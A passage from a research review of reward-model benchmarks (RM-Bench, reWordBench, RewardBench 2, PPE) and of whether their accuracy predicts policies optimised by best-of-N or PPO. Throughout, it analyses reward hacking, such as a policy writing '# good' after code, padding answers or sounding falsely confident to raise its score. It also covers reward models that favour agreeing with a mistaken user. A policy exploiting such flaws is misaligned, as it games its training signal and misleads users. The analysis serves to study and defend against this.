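Part of this may be because RewardBench has become too easy. The newer model also leads on PPE Preference, a harder test that uses real human preferences, by 70.6% to 63.6%.

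Two other reward models make a cleaner comparison.

| Reward model | PPE Preference | RM-Bench Normal | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0 | 74.2 | 62.8 |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 62.4 | 75.2 | 45.5 |

They score almost the same on human preferences and on same-style pairs, but 17 points apart on crossed-style pairs. They respond differently to style, and neither ordinary preference accuracy nor same-style accuracy detects this. Finding out whether the 17-point gap would matter under optimisation requires optimising policies against such models.

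### Edits that should not change the ranking

RM-Bench changes whether an answer is correct. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the text of RewardBench's pairs in ways that should not change which answer is better.

The 28 transformations fall into three families. Nine *controlled* ones use fixed templates, for example to add quotation marks or encode the prompt with a letter-shifting cipher. Ten *naturalistic* ones imitate everyday noise, such as paraphrases, typing errors and speech-recognition mistakes. Nine *domain-targeted* ones apply to code, maths or safety prompts.

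The researchers tested ten highly ranked reward models. The table gives accuracy before and after selected changes for two of them: Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, which outputs a score, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, which reads both answers and names the better one.

| Change | 8B scoring model | 70B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and answers | 91% → 92% | 95% → 95% |
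| Typing errors from neighbouring keys | 91% → 87% | 92% → 90% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 92% → 82% |
| Look-alike characters from other alphabets | 90% → 59% | 92% → 59% |
| Prompt in a letter-shifting cipher | 91% → 66% | 95% → 86% |
| Maths answers exchange formats | 95% → 73% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" after every line of both programs | 93% → 93% | 99% → 99% |
| "# bad" on the right program, "# good" on the wrong one | 93% → 22% | 99% → 42% |
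| Each program followed by the other, which never runs | 93% → 15% | 99% → 49% |

The two rows about comments show the same pattern as the same-style and crossed-style pairs. Accuracy does not change when both programs carry the comment "# bad". But the 8B model scores the wrong program higher 78% of the time when the right program carries "# bad" and the wrong one carries "# good".

The maths result reveals a flaw in RewardBench. In its maths pairs, the right answer always puts the final result in a LaTeX box, and the wrong answer always puts it under the heading "# Answer", so a reward model can rank the pairs correctly by format alone. When Wu and colleagues swapped the formats, the 8B model's score fell by about 22 points, apparently because it had relied on this difference.

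Some drops matter more for exploitation than others. A policy rarely writes Cyrillic letters that look like Latin ones, so best-of-N has little chance to select them. Comments are a more realistic danger because a policy can easily write "# good" after a line of code, and reinforcement learning would make it do so more often if that raised the score.

The 16-point drop on paraphrases is harder to interpret because some of it may reflect real changes in meaning. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and Wu and colleagues checked only a small sample by hand.

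Wu and colleagues measured changes in ranking because some edits make both answers slightly worse, and lower scores for both would then be reasonable. But an edit can also raise both scores by the same amount without affecting accuracy. In best-of-N, an answer with that edit is compared with answers without it, and the added score then decides which one is selected. Wu and colleagues found that scores often changed a great deal even when the ranking stayed the same.

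The scoring model with the highest accuracy on the original pairs no longer ranked first after 18 of the 28 transformations. Wu and colleagues propose a training method that reduces the drops in accuracy but does not eliminate them.

### Which biases remain in recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models for specific biases. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, which scores high on RM-Bench, so the results show which biases a high score doesn't rule out. The fourth is an 8-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older, weaker model built on DeBERTa, a language model from before the chatbot era.

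The length test used school mathematics problems and varied only the right answer. The wrong answers averaged 184 words, the concise right answers 171, and the padded right answers 477. An unbiased reward model would prefer the right answer equally often in both versions. The DeBERTa model preferred it more often when it was padded. Several newer models preferred it less often when it was padded and sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long right one, probably because their developers had tried to remove the older preference for length.

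RM-Bench does not show this reversal. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models that overcorrects, scores higher on Easy pairs, where the right answer is more elaborate, than on Normal pairs. Its scores on another benchmark, RewardBench 2, also rise with length (rank correlation 0.27). The model may reward useful detail but penalize padding, though both make an answer longer. RM-Bench would not reveal such a penalty because its elaborate answers are mostly useful detail.

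Every model also scored answers lower when they expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of only the right answer, with nothing else changed, lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models scored the confident one higher, although the hedged answer is more honest. A policy trained on such scores would be rewarded for sounding certain whether or not it was right.

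To test whether reward models favor answers that agree with the user, Fein and colleagues changed the prompt and kept the candidate answers the same. They used only questions that the reward model had answered correctly without a suggestion from the user, then added one. The table shows how often the model followed the suggestion, beside the Hard accuracy that Liu, Zeng and colleagues report.

| Reward model | RM-Bench Hard | Agrees with a wrong user | Agrees with a right user |
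|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.1% | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 54.8% | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Allen Institute 8B | – | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | – | 63.3% | 60.2% |

The Skywork model that scores highest here on Hard pairs is not the best at resisting a mistaken user. Three models are too few to estimate a correlation, but the difference in ranking makes sense because RM-Bench's crossed pairs vary only length and formatting, not whether a response agrees with the user.

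The remaining two biases were smaller or less consistent. Moving the correct option within a list changed accuracy by 2% to 28%, depending on the model and test.

Fein and colleagues also measured whether rewards depend on which language model an answer sounds like. For each answer, they calculated how much more probable it was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. RM-Bench can't detect this bias in pairs where GPT-4o wrote both answers.

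Most of these measurements come from questions with checkable answers. Fein and colleagues did not test whether a policy trained on the scores picks up the same biases.

### Corrupted steps in a chain of reasoning

The reward models discussed so far score a whole answer, whereas a *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, which should help it detect where the reasoning goes wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested two such models for mathematics by editing worked solutions or the accompanying questions.

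Both models score each step between 0 and 1, but the researchers calculated the overall score differently for each. Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B estimates the chance of eventual success, so they used the last step's score. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is designed to detect the first error, so they used the lowest step score. GPT-4o made the edits, and a second automatic check confirmed that each had changed or preserved the meaning as intended. The researchers also inspected edits that moved the score by more than 0.5.

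The table gives the average change in score after each edit.

| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Make the steps wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Make the steps shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Attach the solution to an unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
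| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The first four edits preserve the reasoning, and both models pass easily. The other four should lower scores sharply but often don't. Skywork's score drops by only 0.15 when an invented assumption is added to otherwise fluent reasoning. Qwen's scores fall sharply on average, but many corrupted solutions still score high. Qwen also gives a solution nearly the same score when the question is missing, so its scores must depend mainly on whether the steps fit together. Tiwari and colleagues cite *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) for a similar conclusion, that such models often rely on shallow consistency.

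Two of these results need careful interpretation. The example of an invented assumption adds "Assuming that a and b are both greater than 20" to a step about remainders. This is poor reasoning, but it doesn't necessarily change the final answer, so a model that estimates the chance of success could reasonably lower the score only slightly. The figures for unrelated questions are inconsistent. The averages show a larger drop for Qwen, but the paper's discussion describes Skywork as the model that reliably detects the mismatch, with most drops near 0.8.

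### What each test holds fixed and what it varies

A test can detect a bias only if it varies the feature behind that bias, and usually only if the two answers being compared differ in that feature. The table sorts the tests on that basis.

| Test | Held fixed | Varied | Correct behaviour | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench Normal | Prompt and style level | Correctness | Right answer scores higher | A style bonus that both answers receive |
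| RM-Bench Hard | Prompt | Correctness and style, in opposite directions | Right answer scores higher | Biases unrelated to length or Markdown |
| reWordBench, same edit to both answers | Which answer is better | Wording or format of both | Ranking stays the same | An edit that raises both scores |
| reWordBench, opposite edits | Which answer is better | A cue that favours the wrong answer | Ranking stays the same | Cues that the designers did not think of |
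| Length and doubt tests | Question and correctness | Padding or hedging | Right answer still wins | Biases in open-ended writing |
| User-agreement test | Candidate answers | The user's opinion in the prompt | Choice stays the same | Biases in how the answers are written |
| Process tests, meaning preserved | Reasoning | Wording of the steps | Score stays the same | Failure to notice bad reasoning |
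| Process tests, meaning changed | Most of the text | Reasoning or question | Score falls | A bonus for fluent style |

Under this classification, "minimal-pair accuracy" can refer to different measurements. RM-Bench Normal is closest to the strict definition, although most of its pairs are not edits of one text. RM-Bench Hard and the opposite edits in reWordBench are closer to what an optimiser does, since they give the wrong answer an advantage that could get it selected.

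None of these tests samples answers from the policy a developer plans to optimise. The mistakes that GPT-4o made in 2024, or that a researcher inserted, may differ from those of a newer policy.

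## How well does ordinary preference accuracy predict the optimised policy?

Minimal pairs are harder to build than ordinary test pairs, so they are worth building only if they predict something that ordinary preference accuracy misses. Ordinary accuracy may miss little under light best-of-N sampling. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that the benchmark scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers those models selected. Published correlations for reinforcement learning are lower, ranging from below zero to about 0.6.

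Most of these studies measured policy quality at the end of training or at its best point. Few checked whether true reward fell while the reward model's score kept rising, so even a high correlation between accuracy and policy quality is weak evidence about exploitation.

### Ten reward models that take turns as gold

To correlate accuracy with outcomes, researchers need many combinations of an imperfect reward model (the proxy) and the gold reward it approximates. Wen and colleagues got 90 combinations from ten reward models. They merged eight public datasets into about 112,000 comparisons and trained ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on them, randomly flipping a different share of the labels for each copy. They then used each reward model as the gold reward, with the other nine as its proxies.

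For every combination, the researchers optimised one policy against the proxy and another, with identical settings, against the gold model. They compared the two with the *normalised drop ratio* (NDR):

NDR = (J(policy optimised on proxy) − J(starting policy)) / (J(policy optimised on gold) − J(starting policy))

J is the average gold reward of a policy's answers. A higher ratio is better, despite the name. A ratio of 1 means that the proxy worked as well as the gold model, 0.5 means that it produced half the gain that the gold model did, and a negative ratio means that the policy ended up worse than it started.

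The ratio measures final quality. In the earlier example, reward model A has a ratio of 0.05 and C has a ratio of 0.25, although C is the only one of the three that the policy exploited.

Wen and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the gold model on answer pairs from RewardBench, and they optimised on the same 2,733 prompts. They ran best-of-N up to N = 1,280, a KL divergence of about 6.2 nats, and ran PPO without a KL penalty.

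| Link between accuracy and NDR | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation (compares rankings) | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Pearson correlation (fits a straight line) | 0.752 | 0.640 |
| Mean reciprocal rank of the most accurate proxy | 0.633 | 0.517 |

The last row shows how well a developer would do by picking the most accurate of the nine proxies. The value would be 1 if that choice always gave the best policy, 0.5 if it always gave the second best, and about 0.31 if the developer chose at random. The actual value of 0.517 is better than random, so accuracy is a useful guide, but it also means that the most accurate proxy gave the best PPO policy for at most four of the ten gold models.

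These figures are also not precise to three decimals. In a later test of different KL penalties with the same reward models, the PPO correlation at zero penalty was 0.484 instead of 0.610. A moderate penalty of 0.05 raised it to 0.669, perhaps because the policy stayed closer to its starting point, where the reward model's errors were easier to predict. But the same penalty lowered the mean reciprocal rank from 0.516 to 0.396, so accuracy became better at predicting the overall ranking but worse at identifying the top-ranked reward model.

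The design also shows why accuracy alone can't determine the outcome. Swapping the proxy and gold reward models leaves accuracy unchanged, since each pair on which they disagree counts as one error either way. But the swap does change the NDR, which took more extreme values under PPO.

### Which answers should the test contain?

Wen and colleagues tested whether accuracy predicts better when the test answers come from the policy that the reward model will guide. They sampled answers from four language models, one of which was the policy itself. For PPO, the policy's own answers gave the highest correlation of the four, 0.648, against 0.527 for the worst source. For best-of-N they gave the lowest, 0.644 against 0.703. Most of these differences are within or close to the margin of error, so the source of the answers seems to matter less than one might expect, at least when the reward models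 differ in random label noise.

The quality of the answers mattered more. The researchers sorted many answers to each prompt by gold reward, divided them into bins, and built test pairs from different combinations of bins. The most predictive pairs for best-of-N combined a middling answer with a poor one, while those for PPO combined a top answer with a middling one. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further, towards answers that the gold model ranks highly, so the proxy needs to order good answers correctly. A test full of obviously bad answers would then be little help in predicting how PPO turns out, which is one of the better arguments for using hard pairs of any kind.

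Adding answers to each prompt also helped slightly. Using five answers per prompt instead of two, and measuring accuracy over all ten possible pairs, raised the correlation with NDR from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. When the total number of answers was fixed, adding answers per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five answers takes more human comparisons than ranking two. When the number of comparisons was fixed instead, extra answers per prompt still helped with best-of-N, though the benefit soon levelled off, and brought no significant benefit with PPO.

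The choice of prompts is another source of error. Under best-of-N, accuracy on code prompts predicted the outcome on code prompts fairly well (0.717), as did accuracy on maths prompts for maths (0.610). Under PPO, the maths figure dropped to 0.145. Training on one kind of prompt changes the policy's behaviour on others, which may be why matching the prompts helped less under PPO.

### What accuracy would predict if errors were pure noise

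Wen and colleagues also worked out what the link between accuracy and overoptimisation should look like in the simplest case. Suppose that the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise,

r = r* + z

and that both parts follow normal distributions centred on zero, with variance σ_r² for the true reward and σ² for the noise. Define

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

An answer with score c then has an average true reward of d × c, so d is the share of any gain in score that is real. (Wen and colleagues call d the "degree of overoptimization", although a higher d means less of it.)

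Accuracy depends on the same ratio. Take two random answers. The difference in their true rewards and the difference in their scores are both normally distributed, and the correlation between the two differences is √d. The reward model ranks the pair correctly when both differences have the same sign, and for normal variables the chance of that is known:

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(√d) / π

Wen and colleagues gave this relation as an integral and solved it numerically, but the two forms are equivalent.

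| Accuracy | Share of the score gain that is real (d) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 0.35 |
| 75% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.65 |
| 90% | 0.90 |
| 95% | 0.98 |

If reward models worked like this, a developer would only need to know their accuracy, and exploitation would be impossible. The average true reward increases linearly with the score, so selecting on the score never makes the policy worse, although this kind of noise makes it look better than it is. Noise with heavier tails than a normal distribution can behave differently. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues observed must therefore come from something that this model leaves out.

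The best-of-N results contained outliers that the formula doesn't allow. Gold reward hardly declined as N grew when the reward model with no flipped labels served as gold, but it declined noticeably for nearly every proxy when the gold model had 15% of its labels flipped. Some of the combinations that showed a decline had about the same accuracy as ones that didn't, so accuracy failed to distinguish between them in the part of the study that comes closest to measuring exploitation.

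The method of building the reward models limits what the other results can show. Suppose people prefer one answer to another with probability p. If a share α of the labels is flipped at random, the training data show a preference of

(1 − α)p + α(1 − p)

With p at 88% and 15% of labels flipped, this comes to about 77%. Flipping weakens the preference but doesn't reverse it for any pair, as long as α is below one half. With unlimited data, a reward model trained on these labels would still rank all the answers correctly, with smaller gaps between them. Its actual errors come from having too little data to average out the noise. The flipping doesn't teach it that long or confident answers are better, which is the kind of error a policy can learn to exploit.

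Two other choices have the same effect. The researchers balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data, which removes one common bias. All ten reward models also learned from the same comparisons, so any bias left in the data affected the gold model too. For example, if a proxy overvalues bulleted lists, the error can't be measured when the gold model also overvalues them. The correlations of 0.753 and 0.610 are thus estimates for reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are. In a smaller test with publicly available reward models, RewardBench accuracy was again positively related to the quality of best-of-32 answers, as graded by GPT-4o, but answer quality differed noticeably between models with similar accuracy.

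### Human votes as the outcome

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, used people in place of a gold model. The human-preference part of their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two anonymous language models. The correctness part contains 2,555 prompts with checkable answers, and 32 responses to each prompt from a single language model. The right and wrong responses are therefore separate attempts by the same model, as in RM-Bench's maths pairs.

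The researchers then trained nine policies, each using a different popular reward model. Each reward model scored 16 answers generated by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 8,000 prompts. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred answer, and another, at a randomly chosen rank, became the rejected answer. The policy was trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones without reinforcement learning. Over six days in September 2024, visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the policies' answers.

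| Reward model | Human-preference accuracy | Correctness accuracy | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 62% | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 60% | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 60.6% | 61% | 1189 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 56% | 1173 |
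| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 61% | 1172 |
| A program that prefers the longer answer | 59.8% | 46% | – |

The policy scored 1178 before training. The margins of error are about ten points either way, so the last four reward models produced no detectable improvement.

Of the dozen metrics that Frick and colleagues tried, plain accuracy on human preferences best predicted the votes, and they report a correlation of 0.77 for their benchmark. Accuracy did better than the correctness metrics and better than measures of whether a reward model ranks the 20 language models in the test set in the right order, which had almost no correlation with the votes. RewardBench scores were negatively correlated with the votes among these top reward models.

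Human-preference accuracy beat verified correctness by less than this suggests. Calculated from the table's figures, the correlation with Arena score is about 0.71 for human-preference accuracy and between 0.60 and 0.66 for correctness accuracy, depending on rounding. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9, so the data can't show which predicts Arena score better. Without Athene-RM-70B, the strongest reward model, the correlations fall to about 0.55 for human-preference accuracy and below 0.45 for correctness accuracy.

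Human-preference accuracy also had an advantage because visitors to the same website supplied both the test labels and the final votes. A reward model that shares any taste they have for long, well-formatted answers would do well on both. A program that just picks the longer answer scores higher on human preferences than three of the nine reward models, but worse than guessing on correctness. Nemotron was the best at recognising when people had preferred the shorter answer (62.7%), yet its policy received the fewest votes. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the Arena scores for style, the correlations with human-preference accuracy fell slightly, while those with correctness accuracy stayed the same.

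OffsetBias, a reward model designed to remove such biases, is the clearest case where correctness accuracy predicted the policy's performance better than human-preference accuracy did. Its human-preference accuracy is lower than the length program's, but its correctness accuracy is the second highest and its policy ranked fourth. InternLM2-20B is a counterexample, because its correctness accuracy is higher than InternLM2-7B's but its policy scored 31 points lower.

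Another result bears more directly on exploitation. The correlation rose from 0.77 to as much as 0.80 when the researchers looked at a reward model's weaker categories instead of averaging its accuracy over categories such as maths, coding and hard prompts. They suggest that the weaker categories matter more than the average because the policy can exploit a weakness in any one domain. With only nine reward models, this increase proves nothing by itself, but they saw the same trend for nearly every metric.

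The votes compare finished policies, and DPO gave those policies little chance to exploit the reward models, because it learns from a fixed set of answers and never searches for new ones that score highly. Frick and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a reward model may need different qualities to work well with PPO. Their best-of-N curves do show exploitation. On a set of coding problems, many reward models selected fewer correct programs as N approached 32 than at smaller N. Nobody has correlated the size of those declines with the reward models' preference accuracy.

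### Strong prediction for best-of-N, weak prediction for PPO

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. Most items have one right answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. To test the benchmark's predictive value, Malik and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, covering maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills, and had each of 113 reward models choose one answer per question. The 0.87 correlation is between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of the answers it chose.

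That figure comes from a favourable setting. Best-of-16 is only about 1.8 nats of optimisation, against 6.2 in Wen and colleagues' experiment, so the reward models had less opportunity to go wrong. The 113 reward models also ranged widely in quality, which makes any correlation larger. The researchers chose a fairly weak language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write the answers, because stronger ones got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing between them gave little information. Current policies are far stronger, so on questions of this difficulty there would probably be less variation in outcomes for preference accuracy to predict.

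The PPO experiment used 17 reward models and the same starting policy, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Malik and colleagues sorted the reward models by how they were related to the policy.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, trained on matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
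| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |

The three reward models built on Llama Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices under best-of-16, but under PPO they barely improved the Tulu policy. The result was the same with a second, weaker KL penalty. The mismatch between the policy and these reward models is subtle, since Tulu and Llama Instruct share the same Llama 3.1 base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own policy's lineage instead of downloading the finished model.

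Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and PPO results is about +0.72, but it is positive only because of the three deliberately poor models. Without them, it is about −0.72, because the mismatched reward models have high accuracy but poor PPO results. Among the nine well-matched models, it is about −0.26, and their policies finished within 1.2 points of one another although their benchmark scores spanned almost 19 points. Low accuracy identified reward models that were bad enough to ruin training, but accuracy had no visible value for choosing among the rest. The other benchmarks that Malik and colleagues checked, including RM-Bench, followed the same general pattern.

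The PPO scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so the table doesn't show whether a policy later deteriorated. The nine well-matched reward models may therefore have differed a great deal in how badly a policy would have exploited them in a longer run.

### Equally accurate reward models can teach at different speeds

Razin and colleagues explain one reason why accuracy does worse for reinforcement learning than for best-of-N. In the simplest mathematical model of a policy, each possible answer y has its own adjustable weight, and training changes that weight at the rate

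π(y) × (r(y) − average score)

where π(y) is the answer's current probability. Answers that score above the average become more likely. Razin and colleagues' perfectly accurate reward model taught slowly because it gave all the likely answers nearly the same score, which left every bracket close to zero.

*Reward variance* is the average squared distance between an answer's score and the policy's average score for that prompt. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise either the true reward or the score by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. Shrinking the spread of all the scores to a tenth cuts the variance by a factor of 100 and increases this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6. They also proved that at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others arbitrarily slowly.

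To test this, they used ArmoRM, an existing reward model, as the gold model and trained five proxies to guide Pythia-2.8B, a small language model. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts had the policy's own answers instead of answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made the sixth reward model, the perfectly accurate one, by squeezing the gold model's scores together.

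| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Across the six reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the training prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. It correlated most strongly with an average of variance and accuracy, at 0.94.

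The negative correlations need care because variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers put the five trained proxies in exactly the same order, so these five can't show which of the two was responsible. The squeezed gold model separates them, but nobody would build such a model in practice. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship depends on which reward models are included. For the five realistic proxies, accuracy on the policy's own answers predicted the outcome very well, while accuracy on the public dataset came close to predicting the reverse. This fits poorly with Wen and colleagues' finding that the source of the test answers hardly matters, probably because random flips damage a reward model's judgement everywhere, while training on unfamiliar answers damages it mainly on the policy's own answers.

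For the first couple of passes, a proxy raised the gold reward faster than the gold model itself did, because its scores were more spread out. But as training continued, gold reward levelled off sooner under the proxies and could decline. The proxies that were accurate on UltraFeedback but not on the policy's answers tended to end in exploitation. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the least accurate on RewardBench had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in score without a matching rise in gold reward. Variance seems to determine how fast a policy moves, and accuracy on the policy's own answers seems to determine whether it moves in the right direction.

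Minimal-pair accuracy, like any other accuracy, doesn't measure the size of the reward gap. A reward model can pass by a gap of only 0.01, as in the Schrödinger's cat example, which gives reinforcement learning almost no signal.

### The "accuracy paradox"

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, went further and argued that moderately accurate reward models produce better policies than the most accurate ones. They trained reward models to score the relevance, factuality and completeness of long answers to factual questions, and saved versions at many stages of training. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 69% for relevance, from 64% to 77% for factuality and from 44% to 70% for completeness. They then used PPO to train T5 language models of three sizes against these versions. For each quality, the best policy came from a moderately accurate reward model.

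The main weakness of Chen and colleagues' study is its outcome measure. They judged the policies with three further reward models, whose accuracies (69.6%, 77.8% and 70.9%) were barely better than those of the best reward models being tested. A reward model that misranks three pairs in ten may well score the worse policy higher, particularly when the differences between policies are small.

There is also a statistical reason to expect this result. Each task had many reward models of middling accuracy but only one most accurate model. If the outcomes are very noisy, the best policy will usually be one trained with a middling model, even when accuracy helps on average. A correlation over all the reward models would have been more informative than comparing the best policy with the most accurate reward model.

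Chen and colleagues attribute the effect to overfitting and note that the best reward models for relevance and completeness gave more variable rewards than the most accurate ones. That resembles Razin and colleagues' explanation, but for factuality the best reward model gave less variable rewards. Chen and colleagues acknowledge other limits, including using one dataset, one reward model architecture and old, small policies. They also stopped each run once the policy had moved a set KL distance from its starting point, to prevent exploitation, so the paradox, if it is real, concerns how well a policy learns within that distance.

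### Counting only the errors that matter

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, tried to improve the accuracy metric by considering which errors affect training. An answer that scores below the policy's current average generally loses probability, so it usually matters little if the reward model misranks two such answers. Their *harm-aware accuracy* therefore counts a test item as correct when every rejected answer scores below either the preferred answer or the policy's average. For example, if the average is 0 and the reward model gives the preferred answer −2 and the rejected one −1, the item counts as an error under ordinary accuracy but not under harm-aware accuracy.

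Some reward model errors even help. If a policy often writes mediocre answers and rarely writes excellent ones, rewarding the mediocre answers can make it settle on them. A reward model that wrongly scores them low keeps the policy from doing so. In the researchers' mathematical model, the time this saves can be arbitrarily long.

Shang and colleagues tested the idea with 13 public reward models and four language models of one to three billion parameters, using reinforcement learning and an existing reward model as gold. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 for every version of accuracy and was negative in some settings. These reward models differ in their training data, base models and presumably their biases, whereas Wen and colleagues' ten differed only in label noise. That probably explains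 much of the gap between these correlations and Wen and colleagues' 0.61. A developer choosing among public reward models faces the situation that Shang and colleagues studied.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, had a similar result. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking by best-of-N results and 0.37 with their ranking by PPO results. The two older benchmarks in the comparison had correlations of at most 0.14.

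*R-Align* (2026) reports that, for reward models that explain themselves before choosing an answer, the accuracy of the final choice correlated only weakly with the quality of the trained policy. A score that also considered whether the stated reasons were sound correlated with it at 0.947 on one dataset. This suggests that ordinary pairs let many reward models choose the right answer for the wrong reason. It doesn't show that sound reasons prevent exploitation, because the outcome was again the policy's average performance. Most reward models output only a number, so there are no reasons to check. For them, the nearest substitute is a pair where the wrong reasons no longer favour the right answer.

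## Do minimal-pair scores predict the optimised policy better?

Two research groups have compared RewardBench with tests whose right and wrong answers are more alike, and both found that the more closely matched tests predicted outcomes better. But the pairs that predicted best were not near-identical, and the outcome was almost always the quality of the final policy or of the selected answers, not the true reward lost to exploitation.

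### RM-Bench and four PPO policies

Liu and colleagues used four reward models from the Tulu 2.5 series, each trained on 60,000 comparisons from a different source. Each had already been used to train one policy with PPO, with the same settings and the same 13-billion-parameter starting model. They measured how much each policy's scores on maths, code and safety tests differed from the starting model's. These changes had a correlation of 0.55 (p = 0.07) with the reward models' RM-Bench scores and 0.21 (p = 0.51) with their RewardBench scores. Both correlations concern final performance, because nobody tracked true reward during training.

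Four reward models in three domains would give twelve data points, and the p-values confirm that number. A correlation of 0.21 has a p-value of 0.51 with twelve points, but 0.54 with eleven and 0.49 with thirteen. The usual 95% interval for a correlation r from n points is

tanh(arctanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

The 95% confidence interval is −0.03 to 0.85 for RM-Bench's correlation of 0.55 and −0.41 to 0.70 for RewardBench's 0.21, so each interval contains the other correlation. If the correlations came from separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. Both use the same policies, which makes the comparison more sensitive, but the difference would still be significant only if the two benchmarks' scores correlated with each other at about 0.84 or more. The true uncertainty is larger, because these calculations treat the twelve points as independent and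 each reward model supplies three of them. The study therefore can't show that RM-Bench predicts better than RewardBench.

Another reason for doubt is that Liu and colleagues scored the reward models on Hard accuracy for maths and safety but on Normal accuracy for code. Their reason was that language models write code in a fairly uniform style.

| Reward model trained on | Chat, Hard | Maths, Hard | Maths, Normal | Code, Normal | Safety, Hard |
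|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 52.8 | 36.0 | 56.3 | 50.7 | 66.1 |
| Stack Exchange | 20.2 | 15.9 | 51.2 | 53.7 | 36.8 |
| Nectar | 15.9 | 63.6 | 47.8 | 49.1 | 46.8 |
| Chatbot Arena | 12.6 | 13.9 | 50.9 | 50.6 | 20.8 |

On same-style pairs in maths and code, all four models score close to the 50% expected from guessing. The Nectar model has the best Hard accuracy in maths, but it scores only 32.1% on Easy pairs, so it was choosing plainer answers rather than correct ones. In code, the four scores differ by less than five points on 228 prompts, with a standard error of two or three points. The correlation of 0.55 can therefore have little to do with recognising small mistakes in maths or code.

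Safety varies more, but the predictor and the outcome overlap there because some of RM-Bench's safety prompts come from XSTest, one of the two tests that measured the policies' safety.

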